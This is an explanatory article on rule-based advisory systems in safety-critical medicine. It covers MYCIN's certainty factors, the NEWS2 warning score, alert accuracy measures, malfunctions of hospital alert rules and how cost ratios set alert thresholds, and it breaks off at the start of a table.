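# Rule-based advice in safety-critical systems: why hand-set thresholds are brittle and how they are recalibrated for new settings

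## What a rule-based advisory system is and how it reaches its advice

A rule-based advisory system applies if-then rules to facts about a situation and gives a recommendation or warning to a person, who then decides and acts. The system is usually a computer program, but it can be a printed chart. Such systems warn nurses that a patient is getting worse, pilots of a possible collision, and air traffic controllers that two aircraft look likely to pass too close. Each rule links conditions on the inputs to a piece of advice. The rule set is all the rules of one system, together with the order or priority in which they apply. Most rule sets contain at least one threshold, or cut-off, the number at which the advice changes. For example, the rule "call a doctor if the score is 5 or more" has its threshold at 5.

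In the United States, the split between software and person has legal consequences. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). To qualify, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional and let that professional review the basis of the advice independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software (law firm Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). A rule with a visible number makes this review fairly easy, but the professional may not know why that number was chosen. The two systems below differ a good deal on that point.

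### MYCIN: from a laboratory finding to a drug

Researchers at Stanford University built the program MYCIN in the early 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for severe infections. It never went into routine clinical use, but its builders documented it in unusual detail. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes a version with 200 rules. One of them is roughly: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test), rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.

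The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (disproved) and +1 (certain) that an expert attached to the rule. Facts had certainty factors too. MYCIN stored each answer a physician typed with a factor of 1 unless the physician indicated less certainty. Physicians did this by entering a whole number from −10 to 10, a scale chosen partly to discourage anyone from reading the numbers as probabilities.

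Suppose MYCIN assigned a certainty of 1.0 to "gram-negative", 0.8 to "rod" and 0.6 to "aerobic". It would take the lowest of the three, 0.6, as the certainty of the conditions as a whole, and multiply it by the rule's own certainty of 0.8 to get 0.48. If a second rule supported the same conclusion at 0.30, MYCIN would combine the two values, X and Y, as X + Y(1 − X), giving 0.48 + 0.30 × 0.52, or about 0.64. Supporting evidence therefore raises the combined certainty towards 1 but never above it.

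A condition counted as true only if its certainty factor was above the threshold of 0.2, so with "aerobic" at 0.2 the rule would not have applied. With "aerobic" at 0.25 the rule would have applied, but its conclusion would have had a certainty factor of exactly 0.20. Unless another rule added support, later rules would then have treated the bacterial family as unknown.

Shortliffe writes only that the team chose the 0.2 cut-off empirically. Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (1984) explains that the cut-off was not part of the theory of certainty factors. The team added it to keep the program from pursuing weak leads and asking the physician needless questions. But the cut-off also determined what the program treated as known, and this occasionally caused errors. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a conclusion to about 0.999. The original arithmetic subtracted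 the evidence against from the evidence for, so one contrary rule at 0.8 reduced the result to 0.199, just under the cut-off, and the program dropped a well-supported conclusion. From about 1977 the program divided that difference by one minus the smaller of the two values, which gave about 0.99 for the same evidence.

Some certainty factors came from published statistics, but Buchanan and Shortliffe concede that most combined how likely a conclusion was with how serious it would be to miss it. For example, the rule that suggested treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas* carried extra weight because that bacterium often kills and resists common drugs. MYCIN's advice later proved to change fairly little when coarser numbers were used. The method spread despite its mixed measures, and *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article, calls it the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based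 systems.

After identifying an organism, MYCIN had to choose a drug. For each organism, it held a list of drugs with the probability that a sample isolated at Stanford Hospital would respond to each. For *Pseudomonas*, the probability was 0.96 for colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin, and 0.65 for carbenicillin. The program treated differences within 0.05 as ties and broke them using experts' ratings of each drug's merits, which put gentamicin first. MYCIN resolved competing rules by ranking the drugs first and then applying further rules that could count against the leading one, based on factors such as an allergy, the patient's age or the site of the infection. Five named drugs, for instance, were excluded in meningitis. If a rule excluded the leading drug, MYCIN repeated the ranking. A drug with only mild objections against it could still be chosen if the case for it was strong.

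The physician received a drug, a dose and sometimes a comment, such as a reminder to change the dose if the patient had kidney failure. The physician could request the next-best choice, find out why the program had asked a particular question, or change an earlier answer and run the case again.

### NEWS2: a handful of observations and one total

The National Early Warning Score does a simpler job for far more patients. Nurses across Britain's National Health Service have used it since 2012 to spot adults in hospital who are deteriorating. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the revised version, NEWS2. A nurse takes six routine measurements and notes whether the patient is on extra oxygen. The nurse then uses the chart to convert each observation into points and adds them up. The last column of the table shows an example for one invented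 patient.

| Observation | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more | 22: 2 points |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less | 95: 1 point |
| Air or extra oxygen | air | – | oxygen | – | air: 0 points |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more | 118: 0 points |
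| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more | 104: 1 point |
| Consciousness | alert | – | – | newly confused or not fully awake | alert: 0 points |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 38.4: 1 point |

None of these readings is alarming alone, but the total is 5, the threshold for an urgent response. The nurse must tell the medical team at once, ask for an urgent assessment by someone competent in acute illness, and repeat the observations at least hourly. A total of 7 or more requires an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, and continuous monitoring. For a total of 1 to 4, a registered nurse decides whether to do more.

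Under a second rule, a patient who scores 3 on any single measurement needs an urgent review by a ward doctor, whatever the total. A patient with a pulse of 135 and no other abnormal measurements totals only 3, which is in the low band, but still gets the review. In the 2012 version, a single 3 ranked equal to a total of 5. The College lowered its rank after an analysis of a large patient dataset found that escalating on single 3s would add 40% to the workload and detect only 3% more bad outcomes. For patients with a form of respiratory failure in which too much oxygen is dangerous, a clinician can switch the chart to a second saturation scale with a target of 88–92%.

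Staff may overrule a low score and call for help whenever they are worried about a patient. But a nurse who thinks the score overstates the danger is supposed to consult a more senior colleague, and anyone who decides not to act on it should write the reason in the notes.

The numbers in NEWS are hand-set, meaning that people chose them from experience, convention or argument rather than fitting them to data. Its designers reviewed the weightings in earlier scores and adjusted them using their clinical opinion. They checked the result with an evaluation on 198,755 sets of observations from 35,585 hospital admissions, which found that NEWS identified patients at risk of cardiac arrest, unplanned intensive care or death within 24 hours better than 33 other early warning scores. The data also informed the choice of trigger levels, so "hand-set" is a matter of degree for NEWS, as it is for MYCIN.

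The two systems differ on who may change the numbers. Shortliffe remarks that another hospital could easily replace Stanford's drug figures with its own. The College, by contrast, wants NEWS2 to use the same points and triggers everywhere, on paper or on screen, so that scores mean the same thing to staff who move between hospitals. Primary Care Notebook's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* notes that a national guideline now also uses NEWS2 thresholds to grade the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and to decide how soon to give antibiotics.

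### Counting right and wrong alerts

Judging a threshold requires counting cases. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 70 will deteriorate, and the system alerts for some of the group.

| | Deteriorates | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 56 | 93 | 149 |
| No alert | 14 | 837 | 851 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of patients who have the event, here 7%. Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger an alert, here 56 of 70, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event for whom the system stays silent, here 837 of 930, or 90%. The person who answers the alerts cares most about the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that concern a real event, here 56 of 149, or about 38%. Most alerts are false, even though the system is right about 90% of patients without the event, because those patients far outnumber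 the patients who have it.

Real figures can look worse than those in the example above. One study that the College cites tested a NEWS total of 3 or more as a screen for severe sepsis in emergency departments and found a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 77%. Among the same 1,000 patients, those rates would give about 65 true alerts and 214 false ones. The number of alerts a ward should expect is also uncertain. The College estimates in one place that about 5% of patients on an acute admissions unit score 5 or more, and in another that about 20% of observation sets in a large hospital do. Nurses observe the sickest patients more often, which may explain part of the gap, but the College does not reconcile the two estimates.

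A true alert can also be useless. If the doctor is already at the bedside, the alert follows the rules correctly but gives no one new information. The table has no column for these nuisance alerts.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients who deteriorate above patients who do not. Unlike every figure so far except the base rate, it does not depend on where the threshold sits. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not (ties count as half). A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For comparison, a three-item sepsis score called qSOFA reached 0.81 in the data that the College reviewed.

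"Calibration" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Probability calibration means that predicted risks match what happens. About 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk should have the event. Threshold calibration means choosing a cut-off for a particular setting and purpose. A score can rank patients well but give inaccurate probabilities, and even when its probabilities are excellent, its cut-off can trigger more alerts than ward staff can handle.

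A NEWS total is not a probability, just as MYCIN's 0.48 did not mean 48 in 100, so someone has to work out afterwards what risk goes with each total. Among 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, 5.5% of those with a first total of 0 to 4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% at 5 or 6 and 27.6% at 9 or more. These percentages may differ at another hospital.

### Why designers choose rules

MYCIN's builders first tried to store medical knowledge as a network of linked concepts, but gave up. Buchanan and Shortliffe's *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* (1984) explains that asking specialists to tell everything they knew got nowhere, whereas discussing difficult patients drew out small, separate inferences. Specialists could read, criticise and correct these inferences when they were written as rules, and could watch what the rules did when the program chained them together. The team had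 concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave conclusions without reasons, so its requirements included advice that the program could explain and knowledge that people could change without rewriting the code. Rules met both requirements, and MYCIN could explain why it was asking a question by printing the relevant rule in English.

NEWS has the same advantages and is simpler. A nurse can add up the score by hand, and a doctor who doubts it can see in seconds which reading produced which points.

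Changing even one rule could have side effects far from where anyone expected them, so Shortliffe recommended running each new version on a library of stored patient cases. In 1976 Jan Aikins, a member of the MYCIN team, wondered in an email whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging the existing ones. A readable rule may also leave out its reason. MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to children below a certain age, because the drug harms growing bones and teeth, but the rule contained only the drug and the age. Anyone who wanted to change the age limit would have needed to know the reason for it. Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) argues more generally that the rules compress a deeper model of disease, which people need in order to understand or modify them.

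Many current systems contain no such rules, but a hand-set number still governs what they advise. In NEWS, people chose both the points and the trigger. In a newer design, a statistical model learns from past records how to estimate risk from a patient's data. It might put a patient's risk at 12%, and the system alerts because people set the threshold at 10%. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), a trade body's commentary, reports that for rules engines, statistical models and generative AI alike, the US regulator asks whether the output gives a clinician something to act on and whether the clinician can assess its basis. The second question is harder to answer for a learned score, since there may be no list of points to read. The threshold is still easy to read, but it can be just as badly placed as one on a paper chart.

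## How hand-set rules and cut-offs fail

### Near the cut-off

The invented patient in the NEWS2 table scored 5, including 2 points for breathing 22 times a minute. The total would still be 5 at 21 breaths, but at 20 it would fall to 3, and the nurse would no longer have to call for an urgent assessment. One breath a minute is unlikely to make that much difference to a patient. Between cut-offs, larger differences don't change the score, so a pulse of 91 gets the same single point as a pulse of 110.

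Chance in measurement can also change a patient's score. A nurse who counts breaths for half a minute and doubles the result can record only even numbers, so a patient who breathes 21 times a minute is recorded as 20 or 22, and the total score is 3 or 5 accordingly.

A measurement error is more likely to change the advice when the true value is close to the cut-off, relative to the usual size of the error. For example, doctors use a blood test called D-dimer to help decide whether to scan a patient's lungs for clots, commonly with a cut-off of 500 ng/mL. If a laboratory's readings scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 ng/mL (a made-up figure), a patient whose true value is 490 has a 34% chance of a reading above 500, but a patient at 450 has only a 2% chance. Repeated testing increases the chance of a wrong result if one high reading is enough. With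 four independent readings, the patient at 490 has an 82% chance of at least one above 500. A monitor that alerts at the first reading above its cut-off therefore has a lower threshold in practice than the one in its rule.

Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, explain how researchers can use a cut-off to study a treatment by comparing patients just above it with patients just below it. The two groups should be alike in almost everything except the treatment, so any difference in how they fare probably comes from the treatment. D-dimer is one of their examples. Some hospitals set the cut-off at 460 or 470, so a patient at 480 would get a scan there but not at a hospital with a cut-off above 480.

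Any rule with a yes-or-no result needs a cut-off, so an abrupt change at that point is not a defect in itself. The harm depends on where the cut-off is. If a treatment's benefits and harms balance for patients right at the cut-off, it hardly matters which side a small error puts them on. If patients well below the cut-off would also have benefited from treatment, they all miss that benefit, and more accurate measurement won't help them.

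### Several conditions at once

Most rules have more than one condition, and errors in evaluating them compound. If a system evaluates each of three conditions correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With ten conditions, this falls to about 35%. Even at 99% accuracy per condition, the system gets all ten right only about 90% of the time.

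Whether a misreading leads to wrong advice depends on how the rule combines its conditions. If the rule requires all three, a single misreading prevents the alert for a patient who has them all, so the rule misses 27% of such patients. For a patient with only two of the three, the rule fires wrongly when the system misreads the absent condition and reads the other two correctly, which happens 8% of the time. A rule that requires any one of the three almost never misses a patient who has them all, but it fires for 27% of patients who have none. Designers who require more conditions to reduce false alerts therefore increase the number of missed ones.

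The 73% figure holds only if the errors are independent, and in real records they often aren't. One wrong entry in a patient's drug list may make all three conditions wrong at once. The true figure can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how much the errors overlap. MYCIN used the certainty of the least certain condition, so three conditions at 0.9 counted as 0.9 together, which is the optimistic end of that range.

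### Round numbers

People like cut-offs that are easy to remember, such as round numbers, but there is no reason for a disease to become dangerous at a round number. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for signs of such cut-offs in mortality records. Without treatment, the risk of death should rise smoothly as a measurement gets worse, but if doctors start an effective treatment at a fixed value, deaths should drop abruptly at that value.

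The team trained a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each measurement, so anyone can inspect one curve with the other recorded factors accounted for. They built the curves from decision trees, which can reproduce sudden jumps that smoother methods would turn into slopes. For each possible jump, they tested whether the curve or a straight line across the gap fitted the data better. They also tested for places where risk peaks and then falls as the measurement keeps rising. The records covered pneumonia patients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center over three decades. The newest of the three intensive-care datasets has 76,540 hospital stays.

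Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Two widely used severity scores, APACHE II and SOFA, have a cut-off for it at 3.5 mg/dL. Under APACHE II, higher creatinine always means higher risk, but in the newest data the risk of death was highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell beyond that. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues infer that dialysis protected the patients with the highest readings, and that some patients with mid-range readings might have benefited from it too.

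Sodium showed a similar pattern in all three intensive-care datasets. Risk rose as expected above 145 mEq/L, the top of the healthy range, but began to fall at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes once sodium reached about 150, a customary threshold for moderate excess.

Other traces faded with time. In the oldest intensive-care data, risk rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another kidney measure, increased from 20 to 35 mg/dL, and then levelled off. Most of that rise was gone in later data. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also smoothed out, but the jump at 80 remained, and may reflect habit more than any written rule.

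This is good evidence that practice changes at round numbers, but weaker evidence about how many patients are harmed as a result. Nobody assigned patients to different cut-offs, and Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that some jumps may come from sparse data. They also report that patients with very high creatinine had a lower risk than patients with healthy levels. Dialysis is unlikely to make people with failing kidneys safer than people with working ones, so something else probably contributes, possibly the inclusion of patients on long-term dialysis, whose creatinine is high even when they are not acutely ill. Lengerich and colleagues do not want to abolish simple scores, which clinicians need for quick and consistent decisions, and they call for prospective studies.

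The same records can mislead anyone who tries to replace a hand-set number with a fitted one. A model trained on them predicts lower risk for severe sodium excess than for moderate excess, because the records show only outcomes after treatment. In the pneumonia data, a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, probably for the same reason.

Cut-offs taken from data can also depend too heavily on the group studied. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, a review of measurements such as peak oxygen consumption, found that published "optimal" cut-offs often marked little more than the middle of that group. A doctor who applies one may be treating patients according to whether they are above or below the average of a different group.

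### Cases that no rule foresaw

Better numbers don't help when the rule set lacks the knowledge a case requires. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described two main limits on large software, the labour of building it and its brittleness on problems its builders had not foreseen. They quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote in 1983 that expert systems are hard to extend beyond their original scope and "usually do not recognize their own limitations".

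McCarthy (1996) gives an example from MYCIN. If a physician told the program that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the course ended, because cholera kills through loss of fluid. MYCIN had rules for choosing antibiotics but none for keeping the patient alive during treatment, and its output did not indicate this gap.

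McCarthy adds that the physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. This is the usual defence of advisory systems, and it's fair as long as the user has the knowledge the system lacks. It is weakest for inexperienced users, who most need advice.

Builders of expert systems usually responded to failures by patching the system. The talk *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* describes how they got a prototype running quickly, showed its failures to an expert, and added a rule for each. Patching can bring a system a long way towards competence, but it only covers failures that someone has already seen.

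When people's specialist knowledge runs out, they fall back on common sense and analogies. A doctor, for example, might think of an infection as an invading army to be contained. Lenat's team wanted programs to be able to do the same, so they set out to write down a very large body of everyday knowledge in a system called Cyc. Cyc grew to tens of millions of statements over the following decades, but the breakthrough that Lenat predicted did not come.

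John Holland, a computer scientist, proposed that programs should learn their own rules. In his systems, many condition-action rules apply in parallel to a description of the current situation. Frey and Slate built a similar system that used 20,000 examples to derive rules for sorting patterns into 26 categories. With this approach, experts don't have to state each rule, but unforeseen cases remain a problem because the examples may not include the kinds of cases that later turn up.

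### Rules that interfere with one another

As a rule set grows by one rule per failure, its rules begin to apply to the same cases. In 1976 Bill Clancey, then a student on the MYCIN project, wrote three rules about whether to expect rain, which *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints. A cloudy sky and a forecast with a 20% chance of rain each counted 0.1 in favour, and summer counted 0.9 against. When all three applied, MYCIN's arithmetic gave −0.71, a fairly confident prediction of dry weather. Clancey's own judgement was 0.5 in favour of rain, because clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more in a season when he expected neither. He had thought each rule valid, but adding them up gave the wrong answer because the weight of one depended on the others.

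The way an expert phrased a rule could also change the result. MYCIN's builders encouraged experts to split "if A or B or C, then D" into three rules. If each rule has a certainty of 0.4 and all three conditions definitely hold, together they give D a certainty of 0.78, while a single rule with the same content gives it 0.4. The builders knew about the discrepancy but left it because they saw no clear need to fix it.

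In hospital software, a setting that suppresses a useless alert can also suppress a useful one. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an organisation that had an alert for patients receiving two anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Its software ignored duplicates given by different routes. That makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, which a patient can safely use together. But the setting applied to every drug, so doctors got no warning when a patient was on both an oral and an injected anticoagulant, a combination that is probably a mistake. Wright and colleagues recommend choosing the setting separately for each drug.

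A large teaching hospital had the reverse problem with much the same drugs. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021. Almost half (49.8%) concerned one pairing, a newer oral anticoagulant with an injected heparin. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of the alerts. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so most of the overrides were probably reasonable. False alerts arose partly because the software ignored facts about the patient, such as ECG results, and partly because it checked for overlapping drugs over too long a period, so switching a patient from one drug to another could trigger the same alert as giving both.

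In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, pharmacists using a different system also judged many alerts irrelevant, including 56.0% of critical alerts and 75.8% of noncritical ones. The most common reason was poor software performance, including rules that needed refining as more patient data became available. The designers may well have had good reasons for each rule, but pharmacists still have to find the important alerts among the irrelevant ones.

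### Codes, drug lists and software that change

A sound rule can stop working even when no one changes it. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that reminded doctors to monitor thyroid function in patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert stopped when someone changed the drug's internal code in another computer system, because the rule still looked for the old code. Such failures are hard to spot because doctors also see no alert when a patient doesn't need one.

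Many rules depend on lists of drugs, and these lists change as new products come onto the market. Wright, Nelson and colleagues collected nine malfunctions caused by rules that mishandled a drug's route, usually by ignoring whether the patient swallowed the drug, injected it or put it in their eyes. Five appear below.

| Purpose of the rule | Drug form that caused the error | Result |
|---|---|---|
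| Suggest a drug to help smokers quit | Varenicline nasal spray, for dry eyes | No alert for smokers who used the spray |
| Suggest a beta-blocker for certain heart patients | Timolol eye drops, for glaucoma | No alert for patients who used the drops |
| Recommend blood tests for patients on cyclosporine | Cyclosporine eye drops | Needless alerts |
| Prevent a second anaesthetic within 96 hours of a long-acting one | Lidocaine on the skin | Needless alerts |
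| Put patients with weak immune systems first for Covid vaccination | Steroid injections into joints | Patients wrongly counted as long-term steroid users |

Wrongly including a harmless eye drop in a rule's drug list can cause either a false alert or a missed one. A rule that warns about listed drugs will flag the eye drop, while a rule that checks whether the patient already has a listed drug will count the eye drop as treatment and miss a real gap.

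The varenicline case shows how small a change can break a rule. When the organisation built its list of drugs for quitting smoking, varenicline was a tablet. In 2021 the US regulator approved a nasal spray with the same ingredient for dry eyes, and because the list was defined by ingredient, it automatically included the spray. One of the researchers discovered the problem after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

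By April 2022, researchers had described 130 malfunctions of rule-based hospital systems in 28 published articles. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same patterns across different organisations and record systems. The causes they list are changes to codes, software upgrades, moving rules between computing environments, and mistakes in conceiving or building the rule. According to a summary by PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, errors most often began when a new rule was introduced. Many malfunctioning rules never worked properly in the first place.

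These counts don't show what share of all rules malfunction. Most of the malfunctions were found because users complained, and users are more likely to complain about a pointless alert than about one that never appeared.

### Keeping a large rule set in order

When a code, drug or guideline changes, someone has to notice and work out which rules it affects. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues at MIT (2025) examined how the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to veterans, does this. They used a hazard analysis, which looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does, and drew on interviews with the department's own experts. The analysis identifies weaknesses but does not count injured patients.

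Three or four people manage the department's thousands of rules. A later set of slides, *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems*, puts the number of rules at about 4,000, or at least 1,000 per person. The same people also write new rules, and requests can wait for weeks.

About a third of the rules come from the software vendor, which doesn't reliably tell the department about new versions, and some installed rules are several versions behind. The staff can't edit vendor rules, so they write extra rules to fill the gaps, and the vendor's next update may conflict with these. Renaming an order or changing a set of codes can also break a vendor rule. The staff usually learn of a broken rule only when a clinician submits a ticket, and if nobody does, they may never know. Detailed logs disappear after 30 days, so the staff can't easily trace when an older fault began.

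No one is responsible for the rules after they go live. The department records the reason for a rule when it approves it, but does not link that record to the working rule. When a clinical guideline changes, the doctors who asked for the original rules may therefore not be able to tell which ones depend on it. MYCIN's tetracycline rule was also not linked to its reason, though on a much smaller scale.

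The slides also describe a gap in drug-interaction checks. The software compares each new drug with those already on the patient's record, but not with others ordered in the same session. If a doctor orders two drugs in one session that are dangerous together, no alert appears, even though all the necessary information is in the system.

The department's software produced 10 million alerts in 30 days, and clinicians overrode most of them (85.1% by one figure in the slides, 92% by another). Thomas and colleagues treat all the overridden alerts as nuisance alerts, which their own evidence does not support. A handful of rules account for much of the 85.1%, and several of those concern business processes rather than care. The 92% includes purely informative messages, for which the software counts a click on "OK" as an override. The share of clinical alerts that are useless may still be high,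 but nobody at the department is responsible for working it out.

### When the exact numbers matter

MYCIN's builders tested how much their hand-set numbers mattered. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper took ten cases from the formal evaluation of the program's meningitis rules and ran them repeatedly, each time rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. The original scale had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1. The table gives their results as reported in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*.

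| Steps between 0 and 1 | Same organisms, same treatment | Different organisms, same treatment | Different organisms, different treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Rounding every number to the nearest 0.2 changed no patient's treatment. When the numbers were limited to 0, 0.5 and 1, seven of the ten patients would still have received the same drugs, although the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases.

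Buchanan and Shortliffe offer several explanations. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, so errors had little chance to compound. A single rule often settled a conclusion, so there was no other evidence to combine with it. One antibiotic also works against many organisms, so a change in the diagnosis often left the prescription the same. A lecture note, *Sensitivity Analysis*, adds that MYCIN cautiously recommended treatment for every organism with a certainty above 0.2.

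The test used only ten cases, and stable advice is not necessarily correct. Clancey and Cooper also changed only the numbers in the rules, not the 0.2 cut-off.

Three years earlier, the team had argued by email about what happens close to that cut-off. Victor Yu, the physician who wrote the meningitis rules, had given many small clues certainties of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15, expecting them to add up. Clancey replied that changes of as much as 0.2 hardly affected which rules fired, provided the numbers stayed above 0.2. Below 0.2, small changes could decide whether the program treated something as known. Four clues at 0.05 combine to about 0.19, just under the cut-off, but four at 0.06 combine to about 0.22, so further rules can fire. Yu insisted that his rules were sensitive to the numbers. The later test on meningitis cases found little effect on treatment, but Clancey's arithmetic still holds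 for any system that adds up weak evidence and compares the total with a fixed cut-off.

Scores with coarse inputs can also rank patients well. *Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?* discusses a score by Horne and colleagues that predicted death within 30 days from ordinary laboratory tests. The score sorted each test result into one of five bands, which discards much of the detail, but it still reached an AUROC of 0.87. Its weights came from data rather than from experts, so it is better evidence for coarse inputs than for hand-set weights.

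Exact numbers matter more when a system has to give a single answer. Buchanan and Shortliffe concede that there would have been reason to doubt MYCIN's choice if it had needed to name a single best diagnosis. A ward alert similarly either goes off or doesn't, and there is no equivalent of a broad-spectrum drug to protect a patient whose score is one point too low. NEWS2 would probably still work with some rounding in its points, but lowering its trigger from 5 to 4 would set off alerts for every patient who scores exactly 4.

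## How an alert threshold is chosen

A lower threshold catches more patients who are deteriorating but also sends doctors to more patients who are not. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many false alerts are worth accepting to avoid missing one deteriorating patient. If the system produces accurate probabilities, that decision determines the threshold.

### From two costs to a cut-off

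Suppose a patient has a risk p of deteriorating. If the system alerts, there is a 1 − p chance that the alert is false, at a cost of C_FP (FP stands for false positive). If the system stays silent, there is a chance p that it misses a real event, at a cost of C_FN (FN stands for false negative). Alerting has the lower expected cost when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

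C_FP and C_FN can include any kind of harm, even wasted time. C_FP is how much worse a false alert is than correctly giving no alert, and C_FN is how much worse a miss is than a true alert. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows that only the ratio between them affects the decision. A hospital therefore has to decide how many false alerts are as bad as one miss, but it doesn't have to put a price on a life. If the answer is 5, the threshold is 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.17. If the answer is 19, it is 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05. At either threshold, the system should alert for many patients who will probably be fine.

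A single threshold is right only if the stakes are the same in every case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to refuse a card payment. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount when it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the risk of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment when the risk is above about 4%. The stakes also differ between patients, since a missed deterioration probably does more harm to a frail patient.

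The formula also works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one. If missing a cancer is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary extensive operation, the formula gives a threshold of 10%. But among 894 women in a later study, the cut-off that did the least total harm was 6%. The model had underestimated risk in that group, where 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. A predicted risk of 6% therefore probably meant a true risk nearer to 10%.

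### Where the base rate comes in

The base rate does not appear in the formula because p already reflects it. If fewer patients on a ward are seriously ill, fewer will have a risk above 0.17, but 0.17 is still the right threshold.

A threshold derived from a cost ratio does not depend on the local event rate or on how the scores are distributed, as long as the probabilities are accurate and the costs stay the same. The event rate does change how many alerts the threshold produces. In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, Boulanger (2026) describes an alert system for cardiac intensive care and derives its threshold of 0.17 from a cost ratio of 5, but then writes that the best threshold depends on both the event rate and the score distribution. That is true of some other ways of choosing a threshold.

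The base rate matters again when the score is not a probability, as with a NEWS2 total. What a score s adds is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that score is among patients who have the event than among those who don't. Multiplying the odds of the event before seeing the score by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. If π is the base rate, alerting is worthwhile when

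likelihood ratio of s > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π.

With a cost ratio of 5 and a base rate of 7%, the likelihood ratio has to exceed about 2.7. At a base rate of 2%, it has to exceed 9.8, so the score must be much stronger evidence to justify acting on it. *Reducing alarm fatigue* (Hussain, Dewey and Weibel, 2017) applies the same formula to bedside monitors. The formula also implies that a NEWS2 trigger of 5 on every ward makes a different trade-off between false alerts and misses wherever the base rate differs.

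### Criteria that leave the costs unstated

Every cut-off implies a cost ratio, though many designers never write one down. If a system's probabilities are accurate and it alerts at a probability of t, its designers are treating a miss as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alert. The usual criteria can give widely different cut-offs, as they do for Boulanger's system. Every five minutes, this system estimates the risk that within 12 hours a patient will need certain drugs to support the heart and circulation, need a ventilator, or die. One of these events followed 4.4% of the five-minute windows. In the table, the cut-off for Youden's index follows from that rate, and the other cut-offs are Boulanger's.

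| Criterion | Cut-off | False alerts treated as equal to one miss |
|---|---|---|
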